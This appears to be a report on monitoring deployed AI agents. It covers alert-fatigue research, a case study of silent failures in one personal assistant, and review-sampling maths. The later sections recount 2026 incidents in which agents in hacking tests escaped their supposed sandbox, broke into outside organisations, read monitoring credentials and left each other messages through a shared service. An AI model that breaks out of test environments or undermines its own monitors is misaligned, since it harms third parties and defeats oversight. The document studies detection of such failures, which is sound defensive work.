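In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use "compliance" for a person's tendency to act when an alert arrives, and "reliance" for the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed failures only reliance. For example, an engineer who has received many false pages has no reason to suspect that the system also misses failures.

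Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group worked unaided. The others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures, and they knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

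| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, unaided) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

In the system with many false alarms, 40 of 72 alarms were true, a precision of 56%, which would pass Ewaschuk's 50% standard. Yet students who had this system responded more slowly than students with no alarm and were worse at telling real failures from normal readings. They still answered 93% of the true alarms. The delay suggests that they read the gauge before responding, as the students at the chemical plant did when they could.

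False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. While the alarm was silent, students who had received many false alarms kept the target in place less well than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that obvious, annoying mistakes may lower trust in the whole system. But in the study by Manzey and colleagues, students trusted silence when it was usually right, however many false alarms they had received. The disagreement is hard to settle from these two studies because the groups in the joystick experiment had only eight students each.

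Students whose alarm missed most failures responded fastest when it did sound. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. A stricter alert rule can therefore improve the response to each alert without letting many failures go unnoticed, but only if someone is watching the raw data, and nobody at the refund shop can do that.

### Alarms on hospital wards and in control rooms

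Hospitals have far more false alarms than any of these experiments. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

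A few patients caused many of the alarms. One, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most recording channels, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged. Another had a heart rate of 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Similarly, a single customer account with an unusual order history could set off the same alert every day, so a team that watches agents should count alerts by source before it tightens a rule for everyone.

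The study counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. Drew and colleagues describe an earlier death at another hospital, which followed several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty could remember hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. This case shows that alarm fatigue can contribute to a death, but not how often it does.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records to measure how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City responded to alerts. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

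Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference. Clinicians also didn't steadily tire of particular reminders. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and flu vaccination becomes less relevant as the season goes on.

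These are associations, and tiredness is only one possible explanation. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder rejected its repeats 88% of the time, perhaps because their original reason still applied. Ancker and colleagues didn't judge which rejections were mistakes. They cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, but also a study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The finding about repeats is the most useful for alert rules, and it supports Ewaschuk's advice to collect repeated firings in one ticket.

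Air traffic controllers also receive many unnecessary alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of collision warnings and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in the centres that handle aircraft between airports. The estimate is based partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't be used as evidence that nuisance alerts make controllers ignore real ones.

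Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for that effect directly in radar records around 497 collision warnings at five facilities (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). Of these warnings, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings did not leave more warnings unanswered. Five facilities are too few to rule out an effect, but the result fits the experiments in which people could check whether an alert was true. Controllers can see the aircraft on a screen, so they may not need to guess whether a warning is true.

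### Whether removing alerts helped

If false alarms and repeats make people respond less, removing them should help, and one study that Ancker and colleagues cite seems to show that it does. After a hospital retired irrelevant drug warnings, pharmacists overrode 86% of warnings, down from 93%.

That fall could happen without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose pharmacists receive 1,000 warnings, accept 70 and override 930. The hospital then removes 500 warnings that they always overrode. This saves the pharmacists some time, but they still accept the same 70 warnings, and the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. To find out whether removing alerts improves responses, a team has to count the real failures that people handled in time, before and after the change.

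A randomised trial, also described by Ancker and colleagues, gives better evidence that the number of messages itself matters. Researchers sent public health messages by email, fax or text message, and recipients' odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. However, recipients who forgot a message may still have acted on it.

Drew and colleagues' hospital silenced its alarm for one type of heart rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. None of that alarm's 4,361 occurrences had coincided with an emergency call, and the hospital expected the change to cut audible alarms by more than 4,000 a month. The researchers did not measure whether nurses then responded faster to the remaining alarms. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, methods such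 as ranking alerts by severity have worked at single sites. Hospitals can therefore reduce alerts, but none of the studies described here shows that patients did better afterwards.

### Burnout and annoyance

Much of the writing on alert fatigue is based on asking recipients how they feel. The review of medication alerts describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects, including interruptions and extra work, in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. In some hospitals, staff had switched the alarms off or avoided them.

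Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the burnout rate among security analysts at 71% and argue that people who review flagged agent runs will face a similar load. They don't name the survey, so readers can't tell who ran it, who paid for it or how it defined burnout. Even a sound burnout survey would not measure how many attacks the analysts missed. Long shifts and staff shortages can also cause burnout, and a tired analyst may still answer every alert.

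Low annoyance doesn't prove that alerts work. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because "we don’t rely on those alerts". A team that surveys its on-call staff should therefore also record how soon they open each alert and what they do next.

### When a quiet channel looks like proof of health

People can also trust a monitor too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes. Researchers call it "complacency" when people stop checking a reliable system. In an opinion piece for RTInsights, *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that better monitors make the problem worse, because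 each month that a monitor is accurate gives people less reason to check. Coney offers no measurements, but the chemical plant experiments show how people can come to trust even a poor monitor too much.

In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty. The first column here is calculated from their other figures:

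| Containers that were faulty | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 82% | 90% | 41% |

Students who could check whether the alarm's silence was correct did so least often when it was correct 98% of the time, and significantly more often when it was correct 93% of the time. This was a sensible use of their time. But the alarm was no better at finding faults in the 98% group, where it still missed one in five. Its silence was usually correct in that group because faults were rare.

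The same thing happens with agents, but to a greater degree. If the refund agent starts issuing duplicate refunds on four days a year, a disconnected alert would be correctly silent on the other 361 days, or 98.9% of the time. Someone who judges the alert by its quiet days can't tell it from one that catches every duplicate. A quiet month is therefore evidence about the agent only if the team knows the alert works.

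The shop can test its alerts by causing a failure on purpose. Once a month, its test program could issue a duplicate refund on a test order without warning the person on call. If no alert arrives, the alert rule or the delivery is broken. If the alert arrives and nobody opens it for a day, the shop has measured its detection delay without losing any money. Coney also recommends reading a sample of the cases that the monitor cleared, and tracking how often people check and how often a check changes the result.

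None of these experiments tests how people respond to the first miss after months of correct silence. The students with a perfect alarm in the joystick experiment never experienced a miss. Those who caught 95% of the missed failures knew that misses were coming, and two out of five trials included one. Noticing rare events during a long watch, which psychologists call vigilance, is a different task from deciding about six containers a minute in blocks of 13 minutes. A team therefore can't use these results to estimate how often someone watching an agent's dashboard through a quiet night would notice a problem.

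### From wards and cockpits to agent logs

The effect of being able to check an alarm is probably the result that applies best to agents, because an agent leaves a trace to read, while a patient monitor's alarm often leaves staff only a moment to look at the patient. But if the log omits the customers' messages, the clerk can't check whether a refund matched the complaint and has to guess, like the students who ignored most of their alarms. Checking a trace also takes longer. Students kept checking when it took 14 seconds, but that is weak evidence that a clerk would keep checking traces that take 20 minutes to read.

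The students at the plant also knew exactly how reliable the alert was, whereas an engineer on the job judges from the last few alerts. With four real failures and 52 false alarms a year, there is a 48% chance that ten alerts in a row will all be false. Someone new to the rota could easily conclude that the alert is never right, even though answering it saves the shop thousands of dollars a year.

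Findings about overload from hospital beds with 187 alarms a day apply better to a detector that flags 43 runs a day than to a single well-chosen rule that pages someone once a week. For the weekly page, the bigger problem is the false alarms that the recipient remembers.

A team can address both problems without making the rule stricter. The duplicate-refund alert could show the order, the two payments and their times side by side, so that a clerk can check the alert in seconds. It could also state how many of the last 50 alerts were real and what those failures would have cost. A new clerk could judge the alert's value better from that record than from ten nights of false alarms.

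## Case reports: silent failures in deployed agents and who noticed them

The people in those studies received an alert and had to decide how to respond. Many failures of deployed agents trigger no alert, or trigger one that nobody can use. The most detailed public record of such failures comes from Wu, who spent eight weeks documenting problems that went unnoticed in the personal assistant he built and runs.

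### Twenty-two incidents on one computer

The assistant has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. It answers its owner on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs gather material, maintain a store of more than 1,100 notes, and send him digests and analyses. It can use models from eight providers, so one can take over when another fails. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 daily checks that compare the system with written rules.

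Wu counted an incident if it happened in normal use between 9 April and 2 June, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked healthy, and ended with a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents met those conditions. For each, he recorded what set off the failure, what spread it and what hid it. He considers the last two more important because a Mac will always produce another malformed character or temporary error, but the software can spread or hide one in only a limited number of places, and he can repair those.

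The shortest failure, in which the assistant sent empty replies, lasted 13 hours. The longest, in a backup to an external disk, lasted 60 days, but that figure overstates the detection delay. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks and elsewhere calls the case a 60-day investigation, so he must have known about the failure for much of that time without knowing its cause.

How long a failure lasted depended on where it occurred, not on how complicated the code was. The next test or run exposed bugs in ordinary code. Failures that lasted for weeks were in places that no test covers, such as the Mac's permissions, the job schedule or the monitors themselves. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. If that holds elsewhere, a team gains far more from noticing failures sooner than from repairing them faster.

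### Five kinds of silent failure

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice. He first sorted them by which job failed, but stopped because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

The smallest class, with one full incident and six lesser events, covers differences between the computer where he tests code and the one where it runs. He tests on Linux, where a standard command called `timeout` stops a program that takes too long. Macs don't come with that command, so a protective wrapper that relied on it failed on every call, with a message that the tool inside was unavailable.

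Four incidents came from a wrong assumption in the design. One job asked a model for a list with a fixed number of lines per entry and found each field by counting lines. Occasionally the model left out a line, so every later field moved up by one, and messages went out with a row of separator characters as the title. Tests don't catch this mistake if their examples rest on the same assumption. Wu now has such programs look for a label in front of each field.

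In five incidents, the software lost an error or removed the important part of it. In one of them, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The system had stopped calling its main provider after a series of errors, and the daytime jobs had then used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's reply contained this explanation, but three programs in a row each cut part of it before passing it on. Wu counts the failure as silent because he couldn't act on the alert he got. An alert rule should attach the original error text, even when it is long and hard to read.

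The largest class, with eight incidents, consists of steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that didn't work. Wu's project gained a new daily analysis, with tests and an entry in the register of jobs, but nobody added it to the Mac's schedule, so it never ran and left no log. Two other programs hid the omission. One looked for only one of two possible warnings, and the other showed a green check mark after the Mac had rejected a schedule entry. A missing-event alert would have caught this only if it worked from the list of jobs that should exist. An alert that learned the usual jobs from the logs would have missed it, because this job had never appeared in them.

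### The error page that became an industry report

The remaining four incidents belong to a class that Wu calls "fail-plausible": the system turns an internal error into fluent, fitting and false output. His main example is the invented "crisis" at Hugging Face, which took five steps:

1. Text that the assistant had collected contained a malformed character.
2. The character cut short a request to a model, and the program that handles such requests returned an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
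3. The job printed that error in the same output stream as its results, and the next program saved it as if it were a finding.
4. A model received the saved text, with an instruction to find connections between subjects. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

Each program did what its author intended. The decisive repair was a single instruction that sends log messages to a separate stream, where no later program can read them as results. Wu also added prompts that forbid the model to invent things and labels showing how reliable each source is. In one job, the phrases these measures targeted became 53–92% less frequent. That figure covers only those phrases, and a model can invent things in other words, so he treats the prompts as the last line of defence.

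An ordinary silent failure gives the person in charge no signal, but a fail-plausible one gives a false signal that no rule counting errors, steps or tokens would flag. At the refund shop, for example, the payment service could return an error page as the result of `issue_refund`, and the agent might tell the customer that her bank had delayed all refunds this week. If the service sent the page with a success code, the log would show seven steps, "ok" and "completed".

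Alerts can cause such output too. In one incident, a monitor sent Wu an alert through the chat, and the software saved it as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told him to change the Mac's security settings. The system now tags every alert and removes it before the conversation goes to the model. Any agent that can read the channel where its alerts arrive has the same risk.

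In one of the four cases, the false findings came from a simple fallback program, not a model. The program ran when the model call in a weekly review job failed, and it sent out leftover headings as if they were findings. The job's status file always recorded that a model had written the review, even when the fallback program had. The output looked plausible enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks.

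### Who noticed

Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant sent, for example when a digest looked shallow or the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. He gives no numbers for the other routes, but describes the share found by running code on the Mac as "high" and the share found by the system's own checks as "rising". Unit tests found almost none, but this is a result of how he selected cases, since a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident.

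Wu then set aside 30 minutes once a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed. He checks for needless alerts and late messages, and considers how much information the messages contain and how good the replies are. These sessions kept finding more than the automated checks did.

The 70% depends on who the reader is. Wu owns the assistant, knows what a good digest contains, and is worse off when he gets a bad one. The shop's customers also read the agent's output, but a customer who received $140 too much has no reason to complain. In the noticing test, a reader counts only if they could recognise the failure and would want to report it.

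The automated checks would have fully prevented none of Wu's first 15 incidents, though they had given a partial warning in two. Wu judged that the checks he added after each incident would now at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. That figure is his estimate, not a count of failures that recurred and were blocked.

The repeated failures somewhat support that assessment. Two days after Wu repaired a script that lacked one necessary line, an automated tool left the same line out of eight other scripts. By the end of the study, he had turned his lessons into 14 programs that scan the whole code base for known mistakes, and none of the mistakes they cover had returned. Eight weeks is a short time to establish that, and the newer scanners had been running for less.

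### Monitors whose own failure looked like good news

Several of the failures were in the monitors, and most of those looked like health:

| Monitor | What it showed | What was happening | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 of the daily checks | a pass | the program ran empty code | months |
| Watchdog script | no alerts | the script had crashed | 7 days |
| Alarms for the message gateway | no alert, or success | the gateway was down | 9 hours |
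| Disk diagnostics | nothing unusual | the Mac denied them access | weeks |

Each daily check was an entry in a file, with its code in a named field. The program that ran the checks looked for the code under one name, but 67 entries stored it under another. For those entries, the program ran nothing and recorded a pass, because empty code can't fail. The shop's token rule would stop firing in the same way if an upgrade renamed the field it adds up. In another incident, the program that summarised the results counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary reported that every rule held even though some checks hadn't finished.

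The watchdog script stopped because an invalid character made one of the Mac's text-processing tools quit. A watchdog sends nothing when all is well, so its silence after it stopped made the system look healthy.

The gateway connects the assistant to the messaging services. During its nine-hour outage, one script detected the problem and logged a warning but didn't alert anyone. Another script restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that it worked. A filter meant to keep Wu's phone quiet at certain hours suppressed the alarms on both channels, including the emergency one.

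The diagnostic tools prolonged the 60-day backup problem. By default, macOS denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk. The tools that listed open files and permissions ran under the same restriction as the backup, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. Wu found the answer only in the operating system's log. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

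In the follow-up to his study, Wu describes looking for more cases of this kind. Between mid-August and the end of September 2026, he read the monitors' code and asked what each would report if the thing it checked had already failed. An alert for the loss of all models searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, and its unit test passed because the test itself supplied the phrase. A weekly health message had been green for three months, but the check behind it tested the last backup model instead of the main one. Another program counted two targets as met although nobody had measured them. For four months, a weekly check for software upgrades had existed only in the documentation.

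A delivery program had the opposite fault and reported total failure whenever a single channel failed. When one channel was down for eight hours, Wu received false critical alerts and duplicate messages, although the other channel had delivered everything.

Most of these monitors could record only success or failure, so they recorded every other state as one or the other. A team can avoid much of this by adding a "could not check" result and opening a ticket whenever it appears.

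### Deliberate faults and independent routes

Wu no longer trusts a check until he has seen it fire. For every new check, he introduces the violation it is meant to catch, waits for the alert and then undoes the violation. He discovered the 67 empty checks this way, when he added a new check, broke the rule it covered and got no alert. For rules that search the assistant's output, he also switches off the rule and confirms that a known bad text now gets through. If the text is still caught, something other than that rule is catching it, so the test has not shown that the rule works.

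When testing an alert, the fault has to enter where a real one would. The alert with the wrong phrase passed its unit test because the test started with an invented log entry rather than one from the agent. At the refund shop, someone could test the missing-event alert by stopping a test copy of the agent and waiting to see whether the phone rings. Doing this once at three in the morning would also reveal a filter like the one on Wu's phone.

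Deliberate faults test only the failures that someone thought of. Wu ran 16 damaging scenarios against his system, ten repeating past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks missed some on the first run and caught all 16 after he added more checks. This result shows that the repairs worked on those scenarios, but not how well the checks would handle a new one.

The gateway outage led to a rule that an alert must not depend on the thing whose failure it reports. Alerts about the gateway being down now use a channel that doesn't pass through it. If the refund shop's agent and its alerts used the same email service, one outage would stop both the refunds and the warning. Shared hardware creates the same problem. When the Mac was shut down during the later trial of Wu's detector, the detector and its watchdog stopped at the same moment. Wu still plans to move one of them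 to a second machine.

After the watchdog went silent for seven days, Wu gave it a heartbeat file that it updates as it runs, and had an independent job check the file's age. That job needs to be monitored too. Two jobs can check each other, and a service on another computer can check both. Further layers of checks usually aren't worth adding.

Adding monitors also introduces new failures. After one analysis never ran, Wu built a program that compares the job register with the actual schedule and corrects any differences. A bug in the program added duplicate entries to the schedule three times. His audits now only report problems, and a separate step handles repairs. He also tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one, because most of his incidents came from interactions between two simple parts that each worked correctly, and every new part adds more interactions.

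### Handing part of the reading to a program

Because a person found so much by reading the output, Wu tried to automate some of that reading. The result was the detector whose trial produced no alerts, which showed how little a lack of alerts can prove. Five fixed rules first search each day's output for patterns from past incidents, such as error codes in a digest or a filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule matches, a model reads the text and must quote evidence for its verdict. A program then discards any quotation that isn't in the text. If none remain, the verdict becomes "clean".

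Wu tested the fixed rules on 14 texts. They caught all six of the past failures he had based them on and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four new kinds of falsehood, such as an invented acceptance at a conference. Four cases are a small sample, and a detector that catches half of all new kinds would still miss all four about 6% of the time. But the design gives little reason to expect better results, because the model reads a text only after a rule has fired, so it sees a new kind of falsehood only if the text happens to trigger a rule. This avoids model costs on days when no rule fires, but it also means that the model, the part of the detector that might recognise something new, reads nothing on those days.

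Even a perfect reader of the output would miss most silent failures. Of the 24 incidents Wu labelled for the test, three were fully visible in the text the assistant sent and five were partly visible. The other 16, including the analysis that never ran and the failed backup, left no such text. A team that has a model read its agent's answers therefore still needs alerts on jobs, permissions and schedules.

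The detector did not fire during the 12-day trial or in the 56 daily runs that followed, up to 5 October. On 18 August, however, Wu read a nightly report and saw that the model had invented a category of source reliability and rated a social media source too highly. He calls both errors textbook cases of fail-plausible output, and he added a sixth rule for such labels the same day. Under the criteria he had set for the trial, a failure within the detector's scope counts as a miss if a person finds it first. The months without an alert therefore include at least one miss, so they count as evidence against the detector.

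The detector also had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the trial, and its ordinary operation alone revealed none of them. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy report and reported the text as truncated because its excerpt ended mid-word. For about two months, its automated tests wrote invented failures into its real history about three times a day. On the day it was first allowed to affect quality scores, its reports were labeled as affecting them, but its verdicts arrived after the program had prepared the material for scoring, so the scores didn't change. Wu found this problem by auditing the code.

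### How much weight one system can bear

Wu studied one assistant on one computer with one human operator, whom he describes as perhaps unusually attentive. He and his AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent coder, and he concedes that others might disagree about whether two or three of them were silent. The study includes only failures that someone eventually found, not any that were still silent in June, so the longest silences may be longer than 60 days.

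The authorship is another reason for caution. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build the system, wrote the incident reports with Wu, and drafted both manuscripts under his supervision. The first manuscript itself describes the hazard of a model turning scattered events into a tidy account. Wu discloses Claude's role and has published the code and all 22 incident reports, so outsiders can check the dates and counts. The 70% figure, however, depends on observations they can't verify, such as who first noticed that a digest looked shallow.

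The mechanisms are more reliable than the percentages because anyone can confirm that empty code passes a check, or that an alert sent through a broken gateway doesn't arrive, regardless of how often either happened to Wu. There is also some evidence from elsewhere that standard metrics miss most kinds of agent failure. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a study by Pandey of seven failure modes in deployed agents, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the agent's output fell by a factor of 6.5, so neither a threshold nor a CUSUM on accuracy would have triggered an alert.

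### Incidents at AI companies in 2026

Larger organisations have security teams and commercial monitoring tools, but some of their delays in 2026 were longer than most of Wu's. Delays and first noticers, as far as the published accounts give them, were:

| Incident | Start | Who noticed first | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent at Meta exposes data | March | not stated | 2 hours |
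| Agents break into Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | its own anomaly detection | under 3 days |
| The same break-in, as seen by OpenAI, whose agents did it | 11 July | OpenAI's responders, with help from Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations | April | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | 12 to 16 weeks |

The Meta case is the least certain. Srikumar and Nguyen report in a single sentence that an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before the exposure was caught. They do not say whether an alert caught it or an employee happened to notice it.

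Automated detection did work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals and that several signals together pointed to the intrusion. The date of detection is unclear. The disclosure says "earlier this week", while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI's chronology lists no activity at Hugging Face after 13 July. If the attack ended that day, the detection would fall on Saturday 11 July, in the previous week.

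Since the intrusion, Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the change suggests that weekend alerts used to be slower, although the company hasn't said so. When it tried to analyze its logs afterwards, the first commercial models it used refused because more than 17,000 recorded events were full of real attack commands. The company then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A team that plans to have a model read its logs in an emergency should first test the model on a log that looks like an attack.

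OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face, although it had received warnings before the break-in. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability in what was supposed to be a closed environment. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | security tool reports suspicious network activity | on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
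| 5 July | alert after a shared service goes down | responders find unauthorised changes and take the service offline; tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | security tool reports unusual account activity | responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognises credentials that OpenAI asks about | the companies find that they may be investigating the same incident |

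The alert on 27 June reached a person, who investigated it and found the right source, but then made a judgement that turned out badly. Suspicious network activity is hard to interpret during a test of hacking, because the test is supposed to produce some. The responders also discovered that the agents were using a shared service to leave each other messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know this when they dealt with the outage in early July. If a ticket had stayed open after 27 June, someone might have connected the two events.

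A fast response mattered on 19 July because the agents read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after the alert, before anyone had begun to stop the tests. The secrets included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the alarm's independence was in doubt by then.

OpenAI claims that the monitor it now runs, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail when it made the claim, and Wu's rules also caught every failure he had used to build them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will also alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the work automatically if the problem stays unresolved. An automatic pause helps when nobody responds to an alert, but somebody did respond on 27 June.

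Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had no alert and started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500, so a small random sample would almost certainly have included none of them. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review and by the second had identified all three incidents, evidence of which had been in the records for up to three and a half months.

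Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, PyPI, the public collection of Python software, automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but fifteen systems had already run the package. News of the removal did not reach anyone who could connect it with a test at Anthropic.

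Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, both believed the tests had no internet access, and the instructions told the models so. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. A small program inside the test environment could have tried to open an outside web page every hour and paged someone if it succeeded. This would have exposed the mistake within the first hour, without anyone having to read a run.

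## Periodic review: what sampling can catch, and what human and model readers find

If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 old runs instead of all of them, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six break-ins. Before leaving a failure to periodic review, a team should therefore know how often its sample will include that failure and how often the reader will recognise it.

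### How many runs to read

If a share p of runs contain a failure and a reviewer picks n runs at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because the sample misses the failure only if all n runs are sound. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount in 0.5% of its runs, or five a day. A sample of 50 runs has a 1 − 0.995^50 = 22% chance of including one. For a 95% chance the reviewer needs 598 runs, which takes a month at 20 runs a morning.

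| Share of runs that fail | Chance with 20 runs | Chance with 50 runs | Chance with 300 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample. After 15 mornings without finding a wrong refund, the reviewer has read 300 sound runs. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a sample 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p is about 1%. Because −ln 0.05 is about 3, the 95% upper bound for a clean sample of n runs is about 3/n unless n is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The shop's 300 clean runs are compatible with ten wrong refunds a day, which would cost $1,400 at $140 each.

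Both calculations are valid only if the runs are sampled at random and the agent hasn't changed. A reviewer who always opens the first 20 runs after midnight never sees how the agent handles the afternoon rush. When the agent is switched to a new model, the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

### What readers overlook

Sampling a failed run helps only if the reader notices the failure. If a reader recognises a share s of the failures they read, s × p replaces p in the formula. With s = 50%, the 598 runs become 1,197, and 300 apparently clean runs put the upper bound at 2% instead of 1%.

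Even careful readers disagree about whether a run contains a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently searched each recorded run of coding, computer-use and science agents for the agent's first mistake, using software built for the purpose. Their agreement on whether a run contained any mistake had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. If each had marked half the runs as containing a mistake, that kappa would mean they disagreed on roughly one run in nine.

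Skimming only the end of a run is a poor way to find failures, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs.

A team can estimate s by adding old runs with known mistakes to the reviewer's sample, without saying which they are. If the reviewer spots seven of ten, s is about 70%. With only ten planted runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the team should keep planting them and combine the results over several months.

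### How often to review

The formula for an alert's yearly gain assumes that every review catches the fault, so the average delay is half the interval T. If each review catches it only with probability c, there are on average 1/c − 1 unsuccessful reviews first, and each adds a full interval:

average delay = T/2 + T(1/c − 1) = T(1/c − 1/2)

This expression then replaces T/2 in the gain formula.

If a fault spoils 0.5% of refunds, a daily sample of 20 runs has a 9.5% chance of including a spoiled one, so the average delay before review finds the fault is about ten days, or 50 wrong refunds. Reading 140 of the latest runs once a week takes the same effort and has a 50% chance, for an average delay of 10.4 days. The schedule therefore makes almost no difference to the delay for a fault this rare. If the fault spoiled every refund, however, a daily reader would find it after half a day on average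 and a weekly reader after three and a half days. Frequent small reviews are the better choice, but only reading more runs will shorten the delay for rare faults.

### Reading more of the costly runs

With a random sample, the reviewer spends most of their time on runs where little could go wrong. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily runs involve refunds above $100. A random sample of 20 runs would contain one of them on average. The reviewer could instead pick ten runs at random from those with large refunds and ten from the rest.

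Say that after 30 days, the reviewer has found 12 mistakes among 300 large refunds (4%) and three among 300 other runs (1%). Adding them up as 15 out of 600, or 2.5%, would overstate the failure rate, because the sample contains far too many large refunds. The team has to weight each rate by its group's share of all runs:

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15%

That is about 345 wrong runs in the month, 60 of them large refunds. If a mistake costs $140 in a large refund and $20 elsewhere, large refunds account for $8,400 of the loss and the other runs for $5,700. The random ten are worth keeping because they are the only way to learn about the $5,700.

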